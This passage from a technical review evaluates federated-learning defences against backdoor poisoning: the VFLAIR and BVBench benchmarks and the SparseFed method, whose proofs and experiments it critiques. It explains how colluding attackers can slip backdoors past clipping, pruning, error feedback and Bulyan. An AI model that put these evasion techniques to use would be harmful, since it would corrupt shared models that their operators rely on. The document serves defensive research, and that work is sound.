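*VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents a library for testing 11 attacks and eight defences in vertical federated learning. The team includes researchers from both earlier studies, so it isn't an independent check. The library covers the 2021 backdoor attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, with drop rates of 95%, 97%, 99% and 99.5%, a wider range than in 2021.

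The library also tests a trainable layer at the label holder without any attack. As in 2020, the layer made almost no difference on NUS-WIDE, where main-task accuracy was 88.7% without it and 88.8% with it. But on CIFAR-100, a harder task, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 42.3%. This part of the 2020 recommendation can therefore reduce accuracy, although it had seemed not to.

Zou and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one score for each defence:

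score = 1 / (1 + √(½b² + ½(m − m₀)²))

Here b is backdoor accuracy, m is main-task accuracy with the defence, and m₀ is main-task accuracy without it. A perfect defence scores 1. The score makes defences easy to rank, but it could place extreme pruning above no defence even if the pruning left the model useless. Suppose that without a defence, main-task accuracy on MNIST is 97% and the backdoor always works. A defence that changes nothing then scores 0.59, while one that reduces both accuracies to 10%, the level of guessing among ten digits, scores 0.62.

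### An independent benchmark from 2026

Zhao and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, tested eight defences against nine attacks in a benchmark called BVBench. They argue that halved images poorly represent real organisations' data, so they used five datasets whose features divide more naturally between the parties. They also trained all models with largely the same settings, so that no attack or defence benefited from a favourable configuration.

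They average backdoor accuracy over all attacks, target labels and true classes, including inputs that already belong to the target class. Since every input gets exactly one label, a trigger with no effect scores 100% divided by the number of classes, or 50% with two classes. Each pair of figures in the table gives backdoor accuracy, then macro-F1, which measures main-task performance averaged over classes, both in per cent.

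| Dataset | Backdoor accuracy if the trigger has no effect | No defence | Pruning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 25.0 | 37.3 / 63.7 | 34.6 / 60.3 | 33.6 / 41.0 |
| KUHAR | 5.6 | 20.5 / 62.8 | 20.1 / 58.9 | 15.7 / 40.9 |
| PTB-XL | 20.0 | 49.5 / 41.9 | 39.3 / 35.6 | 24.4 / 14.2 |
| Vehicle | 33.3 | 73.7 / 83.7 | 67.3 / 84.7 | 57.2 / 82.7 |
| NUS-WIDE | 50.0 | 82.8 / 78.1 | 79.1 / 78.7 | 54.4 / 75.9 |

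Pruning reduced backdoor accuracy on every dataset, but by only 0.4 to 10.2 points. The largest reduction was on PTB-XL, where macro-F1 also fell by more than six points. On Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, pruning did not harm the main task, as the 2020 study had claimed, but most of the backdoor's effect remained.

Noise did much better than pruning on NUS-WIDE. Without a defence, backdoor accuracy was about 33 points above the level of a trigger with no effect. Noise reduced this gap to about four points and lowered macro-F1 by about two, whereas pruning left a gap of 29 points. This reverses the 2020 preference for pruning, although this version of NUS-WIDE, with two classes and five parties, is a different task. On Satellite, KUHAR and PTB-XL, the same noise lowered macro-F1 by 22 to 28 points, so it isn't a dependable alternative.

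The averages may hide attacks that pruning does weaken. Only three of the nine attacks use the returned gradients to infer labels. Three others use the outputs of the attacker's own model, and the remaining three assume the attacker already has enough labelled examples. Pruning the gradients removes less of what these six rely on. Zhao and colleagues don't state their drop rate, and they kept each defence's settings fixed across datasets. A rate tuned to each dataset might do better, but a label holder who doesn't know the attack would have trouble finding it.

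BVBench also includes a defence that normalises the outputs feature holders send, including the attacker's, before the label holder uses them. On NUS-WIDE it reduced backdoor accuracy to 54.0%, about as far as noise did, with a macro-F1 of 76.7%. On Vehicle it made no difference, and on PTB-XL it lowered backdoor accuracy by only about one point. Normalisation therefore helped far more than pruning on NUS-WIDE but did worse than pruning on the other two datasets.

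## SparseFed: how clipping and server-side pruning work together

In horizontal federated learning, the server holds the shared model, so it can decide which parameters change in each round. SparseFed uses this control to combine clipping with top-k pruning of the averaged update. Panda and colleagues published it at AISTATS in 2022. They believe they were the first to use this kind of pruning as a defence, and they also tried to prove that it limits the damage an attacker can do.

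### One round of SparseFed

1. The server picks clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update.
2. Each client clips its update to a length of at most L.
3. The server takes the plain average u of the clipped updates. Every client counts equally, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to have more examples.
4. The server updates a momentum vector R, which carries over 90% of its previous value: new R = 0.9 × old R + u.
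5. The server adds R to a stored vector W, which holds what earlier rounds left over.
6. The server finds the k entries of W with the largest magnitude, multiplies them by a learning rate λ, and changes only those k parameters of the model.
7. The server sets those k entries of W to zero and keeps the rest for the next round. This is error feedback, done here by the server instead of the clients.

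A malicious client can skip clipping, so the server has to check the length of each update or clip it again. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't do either directly, but it can still prune because pruning needs only the sum of the updates.

The preprint contains two versions of the algorithm, and the steps above follow the one in the appendix. In the main text, the server computes R but adds only u to W, so momentum never affects the model. Panda and colleagues say momentum is necessary for convergence, so their experiments probably used something closer to the appendix version.

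Clients could save bandwidth by pruning their own updates. In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin (2025) tries to protect this arrangement against poisoning. Panda and colleagues instead suggest FetchSGD, an existing method in which each client compresses its update into a small table of sums. The server adds the tables and estimates the largest entries of the combined update.

### Why pruning should remove the attacker's entries

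Honest clients all train for the same task, so many of them push the same parameters in the same direction, and the corresponding entries of the update stay large after averaging. The attacker wants behaviour that no honest client is training for, and Panda and colleagues therefore expect that behaviour to require changes to parameters that honest clients rarely move. The averaged entries for those parameters contain little except the attacker's contribution, so they usually fall outside the top k.

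Without clipping, the attacker could simply make its entries enormous. With clipping, it has to divide a limited length among them. Suppose m of the n clients in a round are malicious and send identical updates of length L, spread evenly over s entries. Each entry has magnitude L/√s before averaging and mL/(n√s) afterwards. If an entry needs a magnitude of at least τ to be among the top k, the attacker can get entries through only if

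s ≤ (mL / nτ)²

If a tenth of the clients are malicious, L = 1 and τ = 0.05, the attacker can get at most four entries through pruning in a round. Halving L reduces this limit to one. Clipping alone would let the attacker change any number of parameters by small amounts, while a few parameters could still change by any amount if the server only pruned.

The argument is weaker if the attacker can use parameters that honest clients also change. Honest updates already make the entries for those parameters large, so pruning keeps the attacker's contribution too.

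### A worked example

Suppose the model has four parameters. Nine honest clients each send (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, 0), and one attacker sends (0, 0, 0, 6). The server uses L = 1 and keeps the two largest entries. The honest updates have length 0.73, so clipping leaves them unchanged, but it shrinks the attacker's update to (0, 0, 0, 1).

| | Average | After top-2 |
|---|---|---|
| With clipping | (0.54, −0.36, 0.09, 0.1) | (0.54, −0.36, 0, 0) |
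| Without clipping | (0.54, −0.36, 0.09, 0.6) | (0.54, 0, 0, 0.6) |

With clipping, pruning removes the attacker's entry. Pruning alone does harm here because the attacker's entry is then the largest of the four, so the server keeps it in full and removes an honest client's entry instead.

An attacker who sends (−1, 0, 0, 0) avoids the pruning. The first entry of the average falls from 0.54 to 0.44 but stays in the top two, so the attacker's whole contribution reaches the model. This helps to plant a backdoor only if the attacker can build one from parameters that honest clients are also changing.

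### Error feedback can turn removal into delay

The example so far covers one round. If the clients send the same updates every round, the entries that pruning removes build up in W. The table shows W just before pruning, with a learning rate of 1 and no momentum. The fourth entry is the attacker's.

| Round | W before pruning | Entries applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.54, −0.36, 0.09, 0.10) | 1 and 2 |
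| 2 | (0.54, −0.36, 0.18, 0.20) | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (0.54, −0.36, 0.27, 0.30) | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (0.54, −0.36, 0.36, 0.40) | 1 and 4 |
| 5 | (0.54, −0.72, 0.45, 0.10) | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | (0.54, −0.36, 0.54, 0.20) | 1 and 3 |
| 7 | (0.54, −0.72, 0.09, 0.30) | 1 and 2 |
| 8 | (0.54, −0.36, 0.18, 0.40) | 1 and 4 |

The attacker's entry gets through pruning in round four and again in round eight. By then it has moved the parameter by 0.8, the same amount as with clipping alone, so pruning has only delayed the poisoning.

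If the server discarded the leftovers, the model would never learn the third entry. Honest clients push that entry by a small, steady amount, and it first passes in round six. The attacker's entry grows in the same way, so the server can't tell the two entries apart by the size of their leftovers.

Momentum changes when the attacker's entry passes. With the appendix version, it first passes in round six, but moves the parameter by 1.78 at once. Panda and colleagues also describe a variant in which the server resets the momentum of each entry it has just applied. In this example the reset helps the attacker, whose entry passes in round three at 0.56, because the server keeps resetting the momentum of the two large honest entries while the attacker's momentum builds up without a reset.

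Delay can still help in real training, where updates change from round to round. Honest clients may push the attacker's parameter back before the attacker's change builds up enough to pass. The attacker also computed its update for an earlier model, so the delayed change may no longer have the intended effect. If an attacker takes part only once, the 0.1 it leaves in W may never pass. But in the larger of Panda and colleagues' test settings, on average two of the 100 clients in each round are malicious, so new poison arrives in most rounds.

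A fixed clipping bound also gives less protection late in training. Honest updates shrink as the learning rate falls, but an attacker can still send an update of length L, which Panda and colleagues note can be hundreds of times larger than the honest ones. If the honest updates in the example shrink to a hundredth of their size, the average becomes (0.0054, −0.0036, 0.0009, 0.1), and the attacker's entry survives pruning immediately. The problem is smaller if clients send plain gradients and the server scales them after clipping, but it remains because honest gradients also become small once the model has nearly finished learning.

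SparseFed's theoretical guarantee about utility also relies on error feedback. Panda and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that, without attackers, SparseFed eventually converges as fast as ordinary gradient descent. Their proof covers only one training step per client and assumes that the clients' gradients are correct on average, an assumption that clipping can violate. The theorem also gives little assurance about a run of a few thousand rounds because, in the worst case, one term of the bound is proportional to (d/k)² divided by the number of rounds, where d is the number of parameters. With seven million parameters and k = 1,000, (d/k)² is 49 million.

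### What the certified radius measures

To analyse robustness, Panda and colleagues compare two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same data. One run is clean, and in the other an attacker adds a vector to the averaged update in every round. A certified radius is a proved upper bound on the distance between the two runs' final parameters. This distance is measured in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the differences, while clipping uses the l2 norm, or ordinary length.

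Several earlier analyses bounded how much an attacker could change the model in a single round. Panda and colleagues object that small differences compound, because after the first poisoned round honest clients start from a slightly different model, so their own updates change too. They call the attacker's direct contribution the additive error and this indirect effect the propagation error.

For dense training, in which the server applies every entry, they state the certified radius as

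R = Λ(1 + dc)^Λ ρ

For pruned training, they state it as

R = Λ(1 + wc)^Λ (ρ + 2γ), with w = min(d, 2k)

The symbols mean the following:

- Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds.
- d is the number of parameters, and k is the number of entries the server applies in each round.
- ρ is the most the attacker can add to the averaged update in one round, in the l1 norm.
- c measures how sensitive honest updates are to the model. If two models are a distance D apart in the l1 norm, each entry of their honest updates on the same data differs by at most cD.
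- γ is the most by which the update the server applies can differ from the new average, in the l1 norm. It covers both the entries pruning removes and the leftovers the server adds from earlier rounds.
- w is the largest number of parameters that the two runs together can change in one round. Each run changes at most k, but they may not be the same ones.

Both formulas come from one inequality. Let D be the distance between the two models before a round. The honest updates then differ by at most cD in each of the w entries that matter, or wcD in total. The attacker adds at most ρ, and pruning can distort each run by at most γ. After a round with learning rate λ,

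new D ≤ (1 + wcλ) × D + λ(ρ + 2γ)

For dense training, w is d and γ is zero. Pruning therefore makes the distance grow more slowly from round to round but increases the amount added each round. Panda and colleagues derive this inequality assuming that the server stores no leftovers. The inequality also holds with error feedback, because γ limits how much the leftovers can change the applied update.

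### Two rounds in numbers

Suppose training lasts two rounds with a learning rate of 1, so Λ = 2. The model has 1,000 parameters, the server keeps 50 entries, c = 0.001 and ρ = 1. Then dc = 1 and the dense bound is 2 × 2² × 1 = 8. With pruning, w = 100 and wc = 0.1, so the bound is 2 × 1.1² × (1 + 2γ). The table compares the printed formulas with the result of applying the inequality round by round.

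| Training | Printed formula | Inequality applied twice |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 3 |
| Pruned, γ = 0.1 | 2.90 | 2.52 |
| Pruned, γ = 2 | 12.1 | 10.5 |

Pruning improves the bound only when the server discards little. The printed formulas require γ to be below about 1.15. Applying the inequality round by round lowers that limit to about 0.21, because the printed formulas overstate the dense bound more than the pruned one.

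After ten rounds with the same settings, the bound is 1,023 for dense training and about 80 for pruned training with γ = 2. The benefit of slower growth increases with each round, so pruning can improve the bound over a long run even if the server discards a lot.

Panda and colleagues also give a procedure that computes the radius round by round. It is preferable to their formula, but the printed version adds γ per round, while their proof requires 2γ.

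### Where the proof fails

To get from the inequality to the formula, the preprint's proof has to replace 1 + wcλ with (1 + wc)^λ, which is valid only if the second expression is at least as large as the first. The proof cites Bernoulli's inequality, which guarantees this when the learning rate λ is at least 1. When λ is between 0 and 1, Bernoulli's inequality is reversed. For example, if wc = 10 and λ = 0.1, then 1 + wcλ is 2, but (1 + wc)^λ is only about 1.27.

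A model with one parameter shows that the theorem itself is false at such learning rates. The parameter θ starts at 0 and the loss is −5θ², so the gradient is −10θ, d = 1 and c = 10. Without an attacker, θ stays at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step doubles θ, and the attacker can add 0.1ρ per step. After ten rounds, θ has reached 0.1ρ × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 102.3ρ, but the printed bound is 11ρ, since Λ = 1.

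Learning rates below 1 are common, so this case isn't unusual. For example, Panda and colleagues' convergence theorem uses a learning rate of 1/√(t + 1) in round t.

The repair is simple. For any positive learning rate, 1 + wcλ is at most exp(wcλ), so the same inequality gives

R = Λ × exp(wcΛ) × (ρ + 2γ)

The corrected bound keeps the main qualitative result, that pruning replaces d with the much smaller w in the growth term, but it is looser. In the one-parameter example the bound is about 22,000ρ, while the true value is 102.3ρ. In the two-round example it is 14.8 for dense training, and for pruned training it is 2.93 with γ = 0.1 and 12.2 with γ = 2.

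The preprint defines the attacker's budget, ρ, in the l1 norm, but a remark just below the definition describes it in the l2 norm. The preprint then sets ρ = pL, where p is the share of malicious clients and L is the clipping bound, which limits the l2 norm. The l1 norm of a vector with d entries can be up to √d times its l2 norm, so with seven million parameters the correct budget could be as much as about 2,650 times pL. The preprint does include the √d factor later, when it bounds the size of the leftovers.

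Correcting the norms makes both bounds larger, but it favours pruning in one respect. The attacker's contribution matters only in the w entries that either run applies, so its factor is √w (about 45 for k = 1,000) instead of √d. The distortion from pruning still has a factor of √d.

The value pL also needs adjusting for how attackers enter a round. If a malicious client takes the place of an honest one, it can replace an update of length L with one of the same length in the opposite direction, a change of 2L. The number of malicious clients also varies between rounds when the server picks clients at random. Since ρ has to hold in every round, a budget based on the average share of attackers is too small for rounds in which more of them take part.

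### The bound at real model sizes

Panda and colleagues' main image classifier has about seven million parameters, and they keep k = 1,000 entries per round, so w is 2,000. They derive c = 1/4 for a single-layer classifier with inputs between 0 and 1, which makes wc 500. If the learning rates add up to just 1, the corrected bound contains the factor exp(500), a number with 218 digits, while the distance they measured after pruned training on CIFAR-10 was about 31,000. The bound is therefore useless even with c = 1/4, and a deep network could well have a larger c.

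The dense bound is far larger, with a growth factor of more than 700,000 digits. Pruning lowers the bound enormously but doesn't make it informative. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be tight, but they expect methods that lower it to be more robust in practice. The theorem doesn't imply this, because if two upper bounds are both far above the real distances, the method with the lower bound may still have the larger distance.

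The distortion γ makes matters worse. Panda and colleagues derive

γ = 2L√d × ω / (1 − ω)

where ω is the share of the l1 norm that pruning leaves behind in W. If 2% of the clients are malicious and the attacker's budget is pL√d, then 2γ is 200 times as large as ρ when pruning leaves half of the l1 norm behind. For 2γ to be no larger than ρ, pruning would have to leave behind at most about 0.5%. Keeping one entry in 7,000 is unlikely to achieve that.

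### A small distance does not rule out a backdoor

SparseFed's theorem is about distances between parameters, and even a tight bound on these would not show that a model has no backdoor. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, a project page for a military research programme, nevertheless calls the combination of top-k pruning and clipping a "provable defence".

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "bird" if the total is above zero. Ordinary images score between −1 and 1, and their bottom-right pixel is always black, with a value of 0. An attacker raises that pixel's weight from 0 to 1.1. Ordinary images keep their labels, but turning the corner pixel white (a value of 1) now raises any of their scores above zero, so the classifier outputs "bird". This backdoor moves the parameters by only 1.1 in the l1 norm.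 The parameters can also move much further in directions that don't affect these predictions.

To guarantee predictions, a defence must also link them to the distance between models. Panda and colleagues take the idea of a certified radius from *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a method for certifying models against backdoors. CRFL adds random noise to the parameters and bases each prediction on a vote among many noisy copies of the model. If a clean model and a poisoned one are close relative to the noise, their noisy copies are statistically similar, so when one model's copies favour a prediction by a clear majority, the other model's vote gives the same result. SparseFed has no such vote, although Panda and colleagues consider this kind of smoothing compatible with it.

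Ensembles can certify labels without a bound on parameters. The server trains many models, each on a random subset of the clients, and outputs the label that most of them choose. If enough of the subsets contain no malicious client, the attacker can't change the outcome. Panda and colleagues argue that this doesn't work when there are very many clients. With 10,000 clients and subsets of 100, for example, 70 malicious clients are enough for about half the subsets to contain at least one.

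## SparseFed's measurements against clipping and noise

SparseFed's certified radius is too large to be informative at real model sizes, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. Panda and colleagues found that SparseFed stopped most of an attack that clipping alone didn't weaken at all. Their CIFAR-10 results show a large benefit from pruning, but pruning reduced main-task accuracy more than they claim, and some settings and results are inconsistent between their tables.

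### The simulated federations

Four of the five datasets consist of images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST (clothing in ten classes) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer). Panda and colleagues trained ResNet9, a network with 6.57 million parameters, on the first three and ResNet101, with 40 million, on FEMNIST. They trained a language model on the fifth dataset, which consists of Reddit comments.

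Panda and colleagues simulated a small federation and a large one. The small one had 1,000 clients with randomly assigned images. Ten clients took part in each round, and 1% of all clients were malicious. The researchers say that SparseFed stopped the attack in the small federation and that clipping didn't, but they show these results only as curves.

The main results come from the large federation, in which about 2% of clients were malicious and each round involved 100 clients. On the CIFAR datasets and Fashion-MNIST, each client held images of a single class. A client with only cat pictures sends an update that pushes the model towards answering "cat", so honest updates differed far more than they would have if images had been assigned randomly. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that real devices may not hold such one-sided data.

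The main table of settings lists 100,000 clients for this federation, while the appendix describes 10,000 clients with five CIFAR-10 images each. The smaller number must be right for CIFAR-10, because its 50,000 training images can supply only 10,000 such clients. An average round has two attackers under both descriptions, so the discrepancy matters less than it might seem.

Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 2,400 rounds, so each client took part about 24 times. On FEMNIST, Panda and colleagues split the writers' data among 35,000 clients, 1,000 of them malicious, and used each client only once. They consider this closer to a real deployment, where a phone may never be picked again.

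All malicious clients in a round collude by sending the same update, which they have trained to stay within the clipping bound. On the CIFAR datasets and Fashion-MNIST, they try to make the model give arbitrary wrong labels to 500 test images. Only the FEMNIST and Reddit tests use semantic backdoors. In the image tests, the attackers train on the same images that are later used to measure attack accuracy. A high score on FEMNIST therefore shows that the model misreads the 7s the attackers trained on, but it may not misread new ones as often.

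Without a defence, attackers who controlled ten of 10,000 clients, or one client in every tenth round, made the model learn about 97% of their 500 wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

### Attack accuracy on the image datasets

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, bound 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | did not converge |
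| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | did not converge |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% |

Some of SparseFed's remaining attack accuracy is ordinary error. If a ten-class model is right 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, it will give any particular wrong label to about 2.2% of images. SparseFed's result on Fashion-MNIST is about at that level, and its result on CIFAR-10 is slightly above it. SparseFed considerably weakened the attack on CIFAR-100 but didn't stop it. The model still reproduced about 115 of the 500 planted labels, and chance could explain at most about 1% of the 500.

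The FEMNIST result is the most relevant to backdoors. In the appendix, Panda and colleagues give 1.95% for what appears to be the same test, and 6.72% for a similar backdoor that confuses 4s and 9s. Clipping left both backdoors at 100%. But they don't report SparseFed's main-task accuracy on FEMNIST or CIFAR-100, and they report it on Fashion-MNIST only under a different attack. They don't list SparseFed among the defences that failed to converge, so it presumably trained a working model on FEMNIST, though how good a model is unclear.

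Panda and colleagues say the trimmed mean fails because the attackers' updates are close to zero for most parameters, so few of their entries are extreme enough to drop. Bulyan repeatedly selects the update closest to the others, then takes a trimmed mean of the selected updates. Colluding attackers send identical updates, so the distance between them is zero, and Bulyan treats them as typical.

Bulyan works much better when attackers do not collude. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 non-colluding attackers, Bulyan combined with clipping reduced attack accuracy to 10% and kept main-task accuracy at 83.6%. Both methods also need a value for f, the assumed number of attackers in a round, and a low value may have hurt them. In their discussion of Bulyan, Panda and colleagues assume f = 2, the average number per round. If 2% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 100 clients at random each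 round, about a third of rounds include more than two attackers.

Experiments with Bulyan also took about 20 times as long as those with SparseFed. Panda and colleagues varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10 and found that SparseFed's advantage was greatest when there were few.

The SparseFed paper also reports how far the attack moved the final parameters. On CIFAR-10, the l1 distance between the poisoned and clean models was 31,000 with SparseFed and 73,000 with clipping. The paper presents this as confirmation of its theory, but the comparison needs a control without an attacker, because SparseFed changes far fewer parameters per round and may produce smaller distances between any two training runs. Distance also predicted attack accuracy poorly. Bulyan's distance on CIFAR-10 was 7% below that of clipping, but its attack accuracy was 64 points lower.

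### Two results for SparseFed on CIFAR-10

Another table in the appendix covers CIFAR-10 with 10,000 clients, 200 of them malicious. Attack accuracy against SparseFed is 25.6%, compared with 4.6% in the main table. It rises from 44.6% to 100% against the trimmed mean and from 36.2% to 92.6% against Bulyan.

The likely explanation is the order in which clipping and multiplication by the learning rate are applied. Suppose the clipping bound is 5, the learning rate has fallen to 0.01, and an honest client's gradient has length 4. If clipping comes last, the honest update has length 0.04 and the attacker's can have length 5. If clipping comes first, the honest update is the same length, but the attacker's can be no longer than 0.05.

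In a separate test, also with 200 attackers, Panda and colleagues clipped first. Attack accuracy against SparseFed was 5.6%, which they describe as a decrease of 20 points, so the 25.6% must come from clipping last. The 4.6% in the main table looks like a result from clipping first, or from a bound that shrinks with the learning rate, which has the same effect when clients take one training step per round.

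If so, the main table may compare SparseFed under favourable conditions with clipping under unfavourable ones. The results are easier to interpret side by side:

| Order of operations | Clipping alone | SparseFed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, then clipping | 100% | 25.6% |
| Clipping, then learning rate | 66.0% | 5.6% |

Adding pruning reduced attack accuracy by 74 points in the first row and 60 in the second. Main-task accuracy in the second row was 84.1% with clipping alone and 81.7% with SparseFed. These results are strong evidence that pruning helped against this attack, and better evidence than the main table provides. However, Panda and colleagues report that minor changes to the attack raised the 66% to 100%. They say SparseFed still worked well against the changed attack but don't give the figure.

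### What SparseFed costs the main task

The next table shows main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers, averaged over three runs.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Clipping | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 83.2% |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 80.8% |
| Bulyan, f = 2 | 80.4% |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 79.8% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.025 | 70.5% |

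Panda and colleagues claim that SparseFed reduces test accuracy by no more than 1%. They cite their main table of attack results, which has no column for test accuracy. SparseFed's test accuracy was 3.0 points lower than an undefended model's at k = 50,000, 6.8 points lower at k = 5,000 and 10.2 points lower at k = 1,000. The claim holds only at k = 50,000, and only in comparison with a server that already clips.

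The SparseFed paper also tested two other defences, Krum and the coordinate median. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, which in this federation comes from a client with a single class of images. The coordinate median takes the middle value for each parameter. Accuracy fell to 10% with either method, the same as random guessing.

### Which k produced the low attack figures

The main text gives k = 1,000 for all three datasets with ResNet9 and k = 40,000 for FEMNIST. According to the appendix, however, most experiments used 5,000 on the ResNet9 datasets. The appendix also gives a value of 400,000 without naming a dataset, presumably for FEMNIST. If the 4.6% on CIFAR-10 came from k = 1,000, the defence lowered main-task accuracy by about ten points, slightly more than the trimmed mean or Bulyan did.

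The 25.6% probably came from k = 5,000. In that table, main-task accuracy under attack is 6.6 points lower with SparseFed, close to the 6.8-point drop with k = 5,000 and no attackers. The run with an attack accuracy of 5.6% had a main-task accuracy of 81.7%, higher than k = 1,000 reached even without attackers, so it probably also used a k larger than 1,000.

An operator would benefit most from knowing the attack accuracy at k = 50,000, the setting with the smallest loss of accuracy. Panda and colleagues report it only indirectly, in a test where clipping was applied before the learning rate. They assumed an attacker willing to lower main-task accuracy by up to five points, and scored the attack with their ratio of poisoned data to malicious clients. The score was 0.05 with SparseFed and 0.5 with clipping alone. If 100 of the 10,000 clients were malicious, as in the clipping test, these scores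 correspond to 25 and 250 of the 500 chosen images.

Attack accuracy was about 5% with SparseFed and 50% with clipping, while main-task accuracy was one point lower with SparseFed. This is the best evidence that SparseFed can stop the attack and keep the model useful. But the test used 100 malicious clients, half as many as the main experiments, and the order of operations that favours the defence.

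The same test included the version of SparseFed based on FetchSGD, which also stopped the attack while reducing communication by a factor of ten.

Panda and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing k without knowing the attack:

1. The server divides the number of parameters by the number of rounds in one pass over the data and uses the result as the first value of k.
2. It takes some sample gradients and measures how much of their l1 norm top-k pruning would discard.
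3. If this exceeds a chosen tolerance, the server increases k by the same amount as the first value and measures again.

As printed, this procedure can't produce the paper's values for ResNet9. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes 100 rounds, so k would start at about 65,700 and could only increase. Even with 100,000 clients, it would start at about 6,570. On FEMNIST, dividing 40 million parameters by 1,000 rounds gives 40,000, the value in the main text. An operator who followed the procedure on CIFAR-10 would end up close to the setting that lowered accuracy by three points, and wouldn't reproduce the defence at k = 1,000 or 5,000.

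*Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) gives some independent support for an intermediate level of pruning. The paper tested its defence, LASA, with between 10% and 99% of the entries pruned, under the Noise, Min-Max and ByzMean attacks. LASA was most robust at an intermediate level, and very heavy pruning could sharply reduce accuracy. SparseFed prunes even more, leaving out 99.2% of the entries at k = 50,000 and 99.98% at k = 1,000. It can do so because error feedback saves the removed values for later rounds, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

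### Pruning without clipping, and clipping without pruning

On CIFAR-10 with 100 attackers, Panda and colleagues tested server-side pruning with and without a clipping bound of 3. They report that pruning stopped the attack when the bound was in place, but without it the attackers planted all of their labels by enlarging their updates.

Clipping without pruning did better in a test with a weaker attack, where the attackers didn't train their update to fit within the clipping bound.

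| Clipping bound | Attack accuracy | Main-task accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 69.1% |

Main-task accuracy was higher at a bound of 5 than at 10, probably because the attack did less damage. At a bound of 1, clipping also shrank honest updates so much that the model learned poorly. A bound of 5 was therefore a reasonable choice against this attacker, but it gave no protection in the main experiments, where there were twice as many attackers and they colluded and knew the bound.

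Panda and colleagues found that a tighter clipping bound of 3 weakened the stronger attack but lowered main-task accuracy by more than five points when there were no attackers. They rejected it because they didn't expect practitioners to accept such a loss. By that standard they should also have rejected SparseFed at k = 5,000, which lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and at k = 1,000, which lowered it by 10.2. They show the effect of the tighter bound only as a plot, so it remains unclear how far SparseFed would outperform clipping if both reduced accuracy equally. On EMNIST, the same change of bound had made clipping much more effective.

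### Why the effect of k is hard to isolate

Changing k in SparseFed also changes how much the model benefits from momentum, because Panda and colleagues reset the momentum of the k entries they apply in each round, a technique called momentum factor masking. If k equals the number of parameters, the server prunes nothing but resets all the momentum in every round, which leaves clipping without momentum.

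Suppose honest clients push a parameter by 1 in every round. Ordinary momentum of 0.9 builds this up over several rounds towards 10 per round, but the push stays at 1 if the momentum is reset after each round. The model then moves only a tenth as far per round, and the attacker's contribution shrinks by the same factor if its direction stays the same across rounds.

In the tests that clipped before applying the learning rate, the attack failed at every value of k, including the one with no pruning. Pruning removes less as k grows, so the attack would be expected to succeed at large k. Panda and colleagues attribute its failure there to the lost momentum, which kept both the model and the attack from converging.

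Three results with 10,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, help to separate the effects:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping with momentum | 66.0% | 84.1% |
| Clipping without momentum | 4.6% | 53.1% |
| SparseFed | 5.6% | 81.7% |

SparseFed suppressed the attack about as well as losing momentum alone did, but its main-task accuracy was 28.6 points higher, so a general slowdown of learning doesn't fully explain its success.

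Momentum could still explain part of the difference. Even at k = 1,000, a parameter that enters the top k in every round gets no benefit from momentum, while one that enters only after several rounds does. Panda and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the undefended baseline and kept it for every defence. Clipping without momentum might have done better with a higher learning rate to make up for the smaller steps, though the backdoor might then have returned too. A cleaner experiment would keep ordinary momentum at every value of k, or retune the learning rate for each value. Panda and colleagues say they didn't analyse how momentum affects robustness.

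### The comparison with noise

The main table of attack results doesn't include noise. Panda and colleagues compared clipping with noise to SparseFed in a separate CIFAR-10 test with 100 attackers, and show the results only as plots. They tried the same range of attack settings against both defences. Clipping with noise stopped most of the attack but lowered main-task accuracy by about 20 points. SparseFed weakened the attack further and kept accuracy about 10 points higher than clipping with noise did.

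SparseFed leaves noise out of most of its experiments because of this drawback. Its table of main-task accuracy gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.025, but its text gives a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of about 0.032. The text attributes the variance of 0.001 to Sun and colleagues' 2019 paper, but that paper gives 0.025, the value in the table.

The size of the model probably explains much of the damage. On ResNet9, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 has a length of about 64, compared with at most 5 for the average clipped update. The 2019 experiment used a much smaller network. Weaker noise might have offered a better compromise on ResNet9, but Panda and colleagues don't report searching for a better level, so their results show only that SparseFed outperformed this amount of noise.

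### An untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST

Panda and colleagues also tested attackers who only wanted to ruin the model and sent arbitrary updates of the maximum length that clipping allowed. The model's test error on Fashion-MNIST was 90% with the trimmed mean or Bulyan, no better than guessing, and 20% with SparseFed. The comparison leaves out clipping alone, so it is unclear how much pruning contributed. It also leaves out SparseFed without the attack, so it is unclear how much of the 20% error the attack caused.

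### The Reddit backdoor

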